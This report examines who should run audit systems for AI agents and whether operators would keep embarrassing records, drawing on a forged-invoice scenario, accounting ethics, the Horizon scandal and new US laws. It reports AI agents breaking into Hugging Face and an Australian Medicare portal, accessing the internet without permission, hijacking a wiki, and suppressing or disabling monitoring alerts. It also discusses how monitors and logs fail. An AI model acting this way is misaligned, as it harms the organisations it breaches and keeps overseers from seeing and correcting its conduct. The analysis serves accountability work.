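# Who should run independent audit systems for AI agents, and whether they would keep embarrassing evidence

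## What an independent governance layer does and how evidence can be lost in it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts on other systems for a person or an organisation. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents already delete files, send messages, issue payments and call third-party software. A governance layer is the set of systems and staff, separate from the agent, that records those actions, checks them against rules and reports on them. The operator is the organisation that runs this layer. The audited company develops or uses the agents whose conduct the operator checks.

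The operator could be the audited company, a firm it hires, a nonprofit evaluator or a public body. Several parties could also share a log that none of them controls. Any operator will eventually hold embarrassing evidence, meaning true records that would harm the audited company, the operator or the operator's funder if disclosed.

The question became pressing in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and admissions of similar incidents followed, including an intrusion into an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, and its rival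 Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme. On 16 November OpenAI named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the terms were much narrower than the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes the nonprofit's own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

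### A forged invoice

This invented case recurs throughout. A manufacturer lets an agent order parts and pay for them. A forged invoice for $400,000 arrives by email in the name of a regular supplier. The governance layer raises three alerts: the supplier's bank details changed two days earlier, the sum is larger than any this supplier has billed before, and no purchase order matches it. Each alert goes to a reviewer on the operator's staff, who closes it with the note "known supplier". The agent pays. Four months later, the manufacturer's accountants learn that the real supplier never sent the invoice.

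The bank can confirm that $400,000 left the account. But as Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, traditional logs typically record a payment without linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the task passed from one agent to another. To find out why the money was sent, somebody has to do five separate jobs.

Recording means writing down what the agent did as it did it. Custody is physical and legal control over the stored records. Analysis means going through the records to reconstruct events. Judgement means deciding whether anybody broke a rule and who answers for it. Disclosure means deciding who learns the result and how much of the evidence they see.

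One organisation can do all five jobs, but the technology doesn't require it. Kühlewind and Birkholz, who work at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, write that "a role is a function, not a deployment unit." In their design, the user's systems record the instruction and any approvals, the agent records its actions and the tasks it delegates, and each outside service records the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports about it. A separate store holds the records. An auditor, who may belong to another organisation, compares them with what the user asked for and with the permissions in force at the time. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow the company that hosts an agent to record it, which they say is simpler to deploy but makes it possible for the recorder and the recorded to collude. Their text is a working draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering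 Task Force, the body that sets internet standards, so it shows that engineers can separate the jobs, but not that companies have done so.

The Transluce pilot is a real example of this division, although it audits OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave rather than a payment. OpenAI produced the transcripts of past training and evaluation runs, and it provides the devices and workspace Transluce will use to read many of them. Transluce does the analysis and judging. The two share disclosure. Transluce has editorial control of the report, OpenAI may ask for redactions, and a complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. How independent such an audit is varies by job, since Transluce may be quite free to reach its own conclusions and still depend on OpenAI for everything it reads.

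### Who would want which record gone

In the invoice case the evidence lies in several hands.

| Record | Who holds it | Who would prefer it gone |
|---|---|---|
| The forged invoice and its email | The manufacturer | The forger |
| The spending limit the manufacturer set for the agent | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, if the limit let the agent pay $400,000 without a second approval |
| The agent's log of its own steps | The manufacturer, with a copy at the operator | The manufacturer, and perhaps the agent's developer |
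| The three alerts | The operator | The operator, since they prove that a warning came in time |
| The reviewers' notes closing the alerts | The operator | The operator |
| The payment order | The bank | Nobody who can reach it |
| Budget papers that set how many alerts each reviewer handles | The operator and its funder | Both |

The spending limit embarrasses the audited company. The reviewers' notes embarrass the operator, but the manufacturer would want these kept because they are its best hope of recovering money from the operator. Such a conflict protects evidence if the party that wants the record kept has a copy or at least knows it exists. The budget papers lack this protection. If the funder refused to pay for more reviewers, both the funder and the operator would be glad if the papers disappeared, and the manufacturer may never have heard of them.

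When the audited company hires the operator, the company is also the funder, so a finding against it is a finding against the operator's source of income. A foundation or government that funds the operator has its own reputation to protect, and it may be embarrassed by things that have little to do with the agents.

### Conflicts of interest

Accountants have worked on this problem for longer than anyone in AI. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) maintains a code of ethics that, by IESBA's count, more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to. The definitions here come from IESBA's *The Conceptual Framework* (2026) and neighbouring parts of the code. A conflict of interest can arise when an accountant works on one matter for two parties whose interests in it clash, or when the accountant's own interest in a matter clashes with that of the party the work is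 for. The operator in the invoice case has the second kind of conflict as soon as the manufacturer asks it to explain the payment, because a full explanation includes the operator's own mistake.

IESBA sorts the pressures on an accountant's judgement into five threats. Each has a counterpart in the auditing of AI:

- Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other interest will improperly influence the accountant. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. The two also intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still open. An assessor who wants that second assessment has a reason to keep the host content during the first.
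- Self-review is the threat that people will not properly evaluate earlier work, their own or their organisation's, on which they now rely. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during security tests that two outside testers were running, the UK's AI Security Institute and a private firm called Irregular. The institute had switched internet access on deliberately. Irregular had meant its tests to be isolated, so if Irregular investigated that incident it would be judging its own set-up.
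- Advocacy is the threat that accountants will promote a client's position until they lose their objectivity. An AI auditor would run into it by appearing as an expert witness for a developer in a lawsuit over the same agents it audits. (This one is hypothetical.)
- Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the accountant too sympathetic. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of OpenAI's training against scheming, that is, against models covertly working against their developers. Apollo's new task covers whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control.
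- Intimidation is the threat that actual or perceived pressure will deter the accountant from acting objectively. IESBA's examples include the threat of dismissal over a disagreement. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as its pilot goes on, and OpenAI decides each time, which gives an assessor cause to wonder what a harsh question will cost.

None of these examples is evidence that anyone slanted a finding. In IESBA's code, a threat is a circumstance, and the accountant must judge how serious it is as a reasonable and informed outsider would. If it is too serious, the accountant must remove the circumstance, apply safeguards or give up the work. Apollo gained much of its competence through its history with OpenAI, so removing the circumstance would mean losing some of that competence.

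IESBA also separates independence of mind, which means that nothing compromises a person's judgement, from independence in appearance, which means avoiding circumstances that would lead the same informed outsider to conclude that something has compromised it. Outsiders can inspect only the second. They can find out who pays the operator, who can dismiss it and who owns the servers, but not why a reviewer typed "known supplier".

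### Six ways to lose evidence

Evidence can be lost at any of the five jobs, usually without anyone needing to forge anything. It helps to sort the losses by whether they affect the records' integrity or their completeness. Integrity means that a stored record has not changed since it was made. Completeness means that the operator recorded everything it should have and still has all of it. A log can therefore be missing many records even if nobody has altered the ones it contains.

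Some evidence never exists because nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database query but leaves out what the agent asked for and what came back. They also prove that such gaps can make compliance undecidable, even for a rule that software can check. If the rule is "every payment above $50,000 needs a person's approval" and none of the relevant entries has a field for the approver, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains. Whoever designs the record format therefore determines which rules anyone can enforce from it, possibly years before there is anything to hide. Current tools seldom capture steps such as retries and approvals. If a log omits them, an agent that tried one email, was blocked, reworded the text and then got approval looks the same as an agent that sent one email.

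Evidence may be missing for innocent reasons. In *Frontier Questions 001*, a short essay on a European Commission discussion site, Amberg (2026) observes that the governance layer is itself software, with its own errors and local settings, and asks who checks it. Evidence may also be missing because a service refused to record what happened at its boundary. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design does not solve this problem, or that of collusion across all the roles. From outside, innocent and deliberate gaps look the same. Nian and colleagues treat even telling "this step did not occur" from "this step occurred and nobody recorded it" as an open problem.

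Other records are kept for a while and then deleted. Suppose the operator in the invoice case deletes reviewers' notes after ninety days. If the accountants discover the forgery in the fourth month, the notes are already gone, even though every employee followed the rules. There are also legitimate reasons for short retention schedules. Kühlewind and Birkholz stress that records of agents' work are full of personal data and business secrets, and they leave the question of how long to keep these records to later guidance. Because such reasons exist, someone can choose a short schedule to get rid of embarrassing records without ever having to admit that purpose.

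Someone can also alter the record, for instance by changing "known supplier" to "supplier confirmed by telephone" once the accountants start asking, which breaks its integrity. Deleting the note breaks completeness, even though every surviving entry is genuine. Nian and colleagues grade protection on a scale from none to digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the original system. Of the existing approaches they surveyed, only two offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Run-time delay is a weak excuse for this, since checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in their trials. A tamper-evident log makes later rewriting and deletion detectable, but it can't supply the approver field that nobody included.

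In the remaining cases the records survive intact, and the problem is who gets to see them. The audited company can withhold them from the auditor. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The article is openly hostile, and its publisher discloses that it is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. OpenAI replied that such assessments don't have standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. Security is a fair reason to withhold some material from assessors, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it applies without seeing the material.

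Evidence can also be lost at the reporting stage, when a finding reaches the auditor but not the public. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and it bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will state publicly which requests for access OpenAI declined, and it may say so if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disclosing a gap makes it far less harmful because readers can allow for it, but they still can't tell what was left out. For internal-only models, the board committee will be the only outside reader of the results.

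Finally, evidence can be complete and available but go unread, because agents produce records faster than people can read them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", according to their report, as quoted by Mother Jones. They rated the agents' judgement well below that of human researchers. Such delegation risks what IESBA calls automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Assigning a human reviewer doesn't guarantee that the evidence is read either. In the invoice case, the log can prove who closed each of the three alerts, and at what second, but not that the reviewer opened the invoice.

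## The company that runs the agents keeps the records

In the simplest arrangement, the audited company operates the audit system itself, and its staff do all five jobs. This is also the default, because a company's systems produce logs long before anyone asks who should hold them.

### Why the company might be the best custodian

If the manufacturer in the invoice case had monitored its purchasing agent itself, it would already have had the files that all three alerts depend on: the supplier's registered bank details, the supplier's past bills and the purchase orders. An outside operator would have to work from whatever copies the manufacturer sent. The bank sees the payment order and the email provider sees the email, but only the manufacturer can see how the email led to the payment. A company that develops agents sees even more, including the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

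The company can also act on what it sees. A reviewer with authority over the payment system can hold the $400,000 while someone calls the supplier, whereas an outside auditor who reads the log a month later can only explain the loss. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as transfers of sensitive data, and can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem. The service runs alongside the agent without approving each step first, so a fast agent may complete an action before the check finishes. OpenAI warns customers that the service can miss problems and tells them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

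Confidentiality is another reason for the company to keep the records itself. Every extra copy of an agent's log is another place where thieves could steal prices, bank details and employees' emails. An AI developer's records may also reveal how it trains its models.

The volume of records also gives the company an advantage, because few outsiders could pay to search so much data or even receive it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of past agent activity for misconduct, using about 7,000 dedicated processors.

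The argument from liability is weaker than it looks because the company's incentives change after a loss. Beforehand, the manufacturer wants a governance layer that works because it would lose the $400,000, and a developer that expects lawsuits has good reason to find faults early. Once the money is gone and somebody is threatening to sue, the same liability gives the company a reason to want less evidence in the log, unless it would lose more from the penalty for destroying records than from the records themselves.

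### An audit team that answers to the board

Companies have a standard way to reduce this conflict without bringing in outsiders. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, separates the managers who run an activity and control its risks from an internal audit team that checks their work. The team's head reports to the board. Under the institute's standards, the board should approve the team's mandate and make the final decision on appointing or dismissing its head.

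In the invoice case, the reviewers who closed the alerts might work for the head of purchasing, who also decides how many alerts each reviewer handles. That manager has little reason to ask whether the workload is too high. An internal auditor could sample the closed alerts, find that reviewers had typed "known supplier" on several invoices with new bank details, and tell the board without first clearing it with purchasing. If the audit team also has its own copy of the log, the purchasing department cannot delete entries unnoticed.

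Such a team can also connect facts that different departments hold. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents posting to an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the incident in July did not know that the message board existed or grasp how much it mattered. A team with the right to read everyone's records would at least have had a chance of noticing the evidence in the weeks between.

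A reporting channel for worried employees does less than an audit team, which has to look for problems even when nobody complains. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff raise safety concerns, anonymously if they wish. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, these concerns go to subject experts and senior leaders, and potentially to the board's safety committee. But the channel works only if somebody has noticed a problem and is willing to report it.

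Internal audit cannot change the board's duty to serve the company's interests. If the auditor tells the directors that the alerts came in time and the reviewers ignored them, the directors may fix the staffing but not tell the supplier, the insurer or the public what happened.

### What European law requires of a company's logs

The European Union's AI Act largely lets companies keep the records themselves. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that are relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after sale and supervising it in use. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric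 identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so a deployer whose agent runs entirely on the developer's servers may have little to keep. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other European or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires of them. Neither the provider nor the deployer has to file a copy with anyone else, though a regulator can demand the logs from the provider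 under Article 21.

None of this binds companies yet. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, the Act would probably not cover the forged invoice, since paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list. If it did, a six-month minimum would require the company to keep the agent's log until the accountants discovered the forgery. The requirement might not extend to the reviewers' notes, because people wrote them, not the AI system.

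The articles also don't specify how an outsider could check a log. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a toolmaker's essay on a European Commission discussion site, argues that a record only its author can vouch for is mere documentation. It proposes a signed and numbered receipt for each action, so that anyone can detect a changed or missing entry. The toolmaker promotes a tool that does this and reads Article 12 as requiring such proof. The wording doesn't support that reading, but the criticism is sound, because a company could keep a log for as long as the Act requires even if nobody outside the company could test it.

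### Horizon: the records survived and defendants did not see them

The longest record of what can happen when one side of a dispute controls the logs comes from the British Post Office, a state-owned company. Subpostmasters run most of its branches. They are self-employed, and their contracts made them responsible for shortfalls. From about 2000 the branches did their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu built and maintained. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself had brought most of those cases.

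Fujitsu held two sets of records that could have helped defendants. One was the audit data, a detailed record of each branch's transactions. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract limited how many it received each year without paying extra, and in many prosecutions it never obtained them. The other was the Known Error Log, in which Fujitsu's support staff described faults and how to deal with them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu, the prosecutor's own supplier, held the best evidence of faults.

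The group action *Bates v Post Office* brought much of this into the open. At first the Post Office resisted disclosing the Known Error Log, arguing that it was irrelevant and belonged to Fujitsu. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that bugs had created a real risk of false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. A document before him showed that in 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug affecting about sixty branches. They listed the risks of the bug becoming known, including that this might affect pending court cases and help branches to blame Horizon.

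In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate them or disclose them to defendants, and that this made the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. The judgment also describes written advice from 2013 in which Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, said he had been told of an instruction to shred the minutes of a conference call about Horizon's faults. He warned that the duty to record and retain such material could not be avoided in that way. The appellants' lawyers did not see his advice until late 2020.

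The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams also concluded, in the first volume of its report in July 2025, that a number of senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early system could make errors, while the Post Office kept maintaining that its data was always accurate.

Fujitsu had kept much of the evidence, so a court could eventually establish what had happened. The most serious failure was in disclosure, and it lasted well over a decade because the people who needed the records had no copy and, in many cases, didn't know what to ask for. Horizon was accounting software, not an AI agent, and one scandal doesn't show how often companies behave this way.

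The same could happen over the forged invoice. Suppose the manufacturer accuses a purchasing clerk of changing the supplier's bank details and taking part in the fraud. The agent's log would show that the agent made the change after reading the forged email. If only the manufacturer has the log, the clerk must rely on the accuser to produce it.

### The Medicare portal: eight weeks to find and four to tell

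The breach of an Australian government website by an OpenAI model in 2026 is a more relevant case, because the records concern an AI agent and the company did come forward. As a training exercise, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and broke into a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Most of the dates come from documents tabled in parliament on 23 November and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

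| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public |
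| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry |

During the first gap, of nearly eight weeks, OpenAI failed to analyze evidence that had existed since June. It found the evidence only when the Hugging Face attack prompted a search of earlier runs. During the second gap, of at least 29 days, it knew of the evidence but failed to disclose it. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that its response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner.

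The notice was also inaccurate, despite the extra month. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). OpenAI's public statement of 28 September, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, says that the model retrieved internal files and credentials. The review may have found more in the meantime, but Services Australia had to rely on OpenAI's word for both accounts of what the model had taken.

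Yet the episode also supplies the best evidence for company custody. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI kept a record that embarrassed it, searched for it at great expense and told the victim, and it has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Its monitoring has apparently improved too. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that real-time alarms had let the company warn New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. The review reaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. A company that deleted its logs at the AI Act's six-month minimum would by October have lost the first five months of that period. (The Act generally exempts research and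 testing before a product reaches the market, so it might not have required these logs at all.)

Other incidents count against relying on OpenAI to disclose problems voluntarily. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts OpenAI's reply that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of shared software, only after outsiders had made them public. OpenAI may sincerely have thought the wiki incident trivial, but it decided alone whether to disclose its own conduct, using records that only it could read.

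### Voluntary deadlines and a lawsuit

On 16 September, between the email to Services Australia and the prime minister's announcement, OpenAI published a procedure for such decisions. As Fried and Sabin (2026) describe it in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case of a model acting against instructions, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to report a case publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details of any case. Employees who think their colleagues have wrongly kept an incident quiet can appeal to senior leadership.

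The short deadlines would probably not have helped Services Australia. OpenAI says the slow track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. The Medicare breach fits that description well, and the forged invoice would too, because it involves a supplier and a bank. Kwon later promised to notify affected parties at once, even with partial information. This covers the more urgent need but, like the deadlines, is only a promise. The appeal goes to executives, who may have the most to lose from publication, rather than to the board or an outsider.

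OpenAI said it was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard. That is only partly true. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. But those reports go to European regulators and would not have reached Canberra. In the United States, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure.

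California is suing OpenAI under older laws. Its suit of 16 November alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, claiming that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state wants court orders, repayment of profits and $2,500 for each violation it proves. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes the state's allegation that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

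The complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. If so, the agents under review could interfere with the records, and a company that keeps the only log could lose evidence even if no employee wanted that to happen.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit's 80 incidents are cases that OpenAI itself reported to the attorney general's office, which had subpoenaed it in October, not 80 separately confirmed attacks. A company that had kept fewer records, or searched its logs less thoroughly, would have had fewer incidents to report.

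## A private auditor, hired by the company and licensed by the state

A company that hires an outside firm to run its governance layer no longer has the only copy of the records, if the contract gives the firm one. The state decides which firms may do this work and what they owe the public. Financial auditing already works roughly like this. A listed company pays its auditor, and a public authority licenses the auditor. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that apply parts of this model to AI.

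### What a private firm can offer

Judging an AI system takes more kinds of expertise than most companies employ. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and colleagues list fields from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The manufacturer in the invoice case could hardly justify a full-time specialist in payment fraud, but an audit firm with forty such clients could. The firm could also try to match AI companies' salaries, which few public bodies can do, and hire more people when demand rises without waiting for a legislature to approve the money.

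A firm with many clients can also notice patterns that don't appear in any single client's log. Suppose the forger sent similar invoices to three manufacturers, all naming the same bank account. Each manufacturer would see only one supplier with new bank details. A firm that served all three could notice the repeated account number and stop the second and third payments, if its contracts let it compare clients' data.

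Competition may improve the methods too. One firm might pick one in every fifty closed alerts and ask the reviewer what they looked at. Another might send harmless forged invoices through the system and count how many the reviewers stop. Companies that fear fraud will prefer whichever method catches more of it, so no regulator has to guess in advance which one works better.

Outside custody could also help people who have no contract with the operator. The accused purchasing clerk, for example, could ask a court for the operator's copy of the log. But the operator depends on the manufacturer's fees, so it might favor the manufacturer. The usual answer is that a firm will not risk its reputation for one client.

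### Why many clients might keep an auditor honest

*Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, is the classic argument for this answer. She defines audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. She takes the auditor's skill as given and examines whether an auditor who finds a breach will report it.

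1. A new auditor must spend money learning the client's business, and a client that changes auditors has costs of its own.
2. An auditor already in place can therefore charge somewhat more than each year's audit costs it before a rival can undercut it. DeAngelo calls this surplus a quasi-rent. It lasts only as long as the client stays.
3. A client that dislikes a finding can threaten to leave. By hiding the finding, the auditor keeps that client's quasi-rent.
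4. If the truth comes out, other clients may leave or pay less, because the auditor's signature has lost value. Their quasi-rents work like a deposit that the auditor forfeits for dishonesty.
5. The larger this deposit is compared with what one client pays, the weaker the reason to hide anything.

A simplified calculation shows how many clients an auditor needs before honesty pays. Suppose it has *n* clients, each worth the same quasi-rent *q*, and is certain to lose one of them if it reports honestly. Let *p* be the chance that a hidden finding comes out and *s* the share of its other quasi-rents that the auditor would then lose. Hiding the finding saves *q* but carries an expected loss of *p* × *s* × (*n* − 1) × *q*, so honesty pays when *p* × *s* × (*n* − 1) is greater than 1. If the chance of exposure is 10% and exposure would cost the auditor half its other business, it needs more than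 21 clients. If the client threatening to leave is worth ten times as much as each of the others, it needs more than 200 others.

The argument therefore holds only if other people can find out about the dishonest report and then punish the auditor for it. If nobody can find out, the number of clients makes no difference. Clients who bought the audit only because the law required it may not mind a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency could even bring in business.

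In the invoice case, exposure is likely because the real supplier will eventually ask about its bills. But an auditor that ignored signs of an agent evading its monitoring might never be found out. Few companies develop the most powerful models, so an auditor specializing in them would also have few other clients to lose. With six equally valuable clients, it would gain by hiding a finding about one of them unless the chance of exposure was above 20%, even if exposure cost it the other five. A large accounting firm that audited AI as a sideline would have much more to lose.

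The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recalls that customers abandoned Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, after the Enron scandal. The punishment DeAngelo described therefore does happen. But Andersen had thousands of clients to lose, and the scandal still happened. We can't tell from one failure how often the fear of losing clients has kept other auditors honest.

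DeAngelo's reasoning implies that a large auditor has more reason than a small one to report honestly. But once it has hidden or missed a finding, it also has more to lose from any record that proves it. The operator's notes reading "known supplier" would show all its clients that its reviewers may close alerts without opening the invoice, so an operator with two hundred clients would have more reason to want those notes gone than one with two.

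### Regulatory markets

A licence could replace some of the punishment that clients fail to provide. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures lack the knowledge to write detailed technical rules for AI, while industry self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. Their plan divides the work. The government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one. The private regulator works out the detailed rules and enforces them on its clients. If it fails to deliver the results, the government can take away its licence. (Clark's own company would be one of the customers.)

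For agents that pay invoices, the government might set a maximum rate of payments to forgers. One private regulator might limit how many alerts a reviewer handles in a day, and another might require a telephone call whenever bank details change. The manufacturer would choose between them. A regulator whose clients kept paying forgers would lose its licence, and with it all its clients at once, whatever they thought of the regulator. In the calculation above, *s* would therefore be 100%.

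Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a looser version that uses independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government recognises to check AI developers or systems against set standards. According to Scholl, participation is voluntary, but developers who take part must get a certificate from a licensed verifier, and in return they gain partial protection from liability. Fathom's verifier can only withdraw the certificate, which would end its own fees, whereas Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulator penalise its client. Freedman argues that the scheme would "insulate the facts" about an AI system from political decisions about what to force companies to do. Scholl doubts this, noting that the safety of vaccines has not kept them out of politics.

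Fathom took the idea to California's legislature, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the group as the bill's source. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the successive drafts, which dropped much of the plan. At first, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The victim's best evidence would often have been in records held by the developer and the verifier it had paid. A later draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law contains neither the presumption nor the commission.

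### What California and Illinois enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to recognise expert verifiers (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois acted in July with SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

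| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Nobody | Nobody | Developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, every year |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer or user, if it wants an audit | The audited company, unless another law provides otherwise | The developer |
| The state's control over auditors | Designates those with proven expertise and can withdraw the designation | Bars unregistered firms from auditing compliance with state law | No licence or registry |
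| Main conflicts barred | Pay that depends on the result; control by the audited company | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work | A financial interest of either party in the other; pay that depends on the result |
| What must be kept | Unredacted versions of the verifier's own filings, for five years | Information given to the client and the basis of the results, for ten years, by the auditor | The full report, for as long as the model is in use plus five years, by the developer |
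| What goes to the public or the state | A yearly report on the verifier's methods and funding | The auditor's registration details | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |
| Start | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors, and California does the reverse. Neither has enacted the full regulatory market, in which a company must hire a verifier and the verifier must produce results to keep its licence. None of the three laws would require the manufacturer to have its purchasing agent audited.

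Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813, which he wrote, as a voluntary framework. A company audited under it gains little protection in court, where the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. The agency's rules for suspending a verifier must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest and failure to keep adequate documentation. The documentation ground could matter a good deal for embarrassing evidence, but the agency must define "adequate." Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help it set the standards. The verifier's yearly report need not include any findings about its clients.

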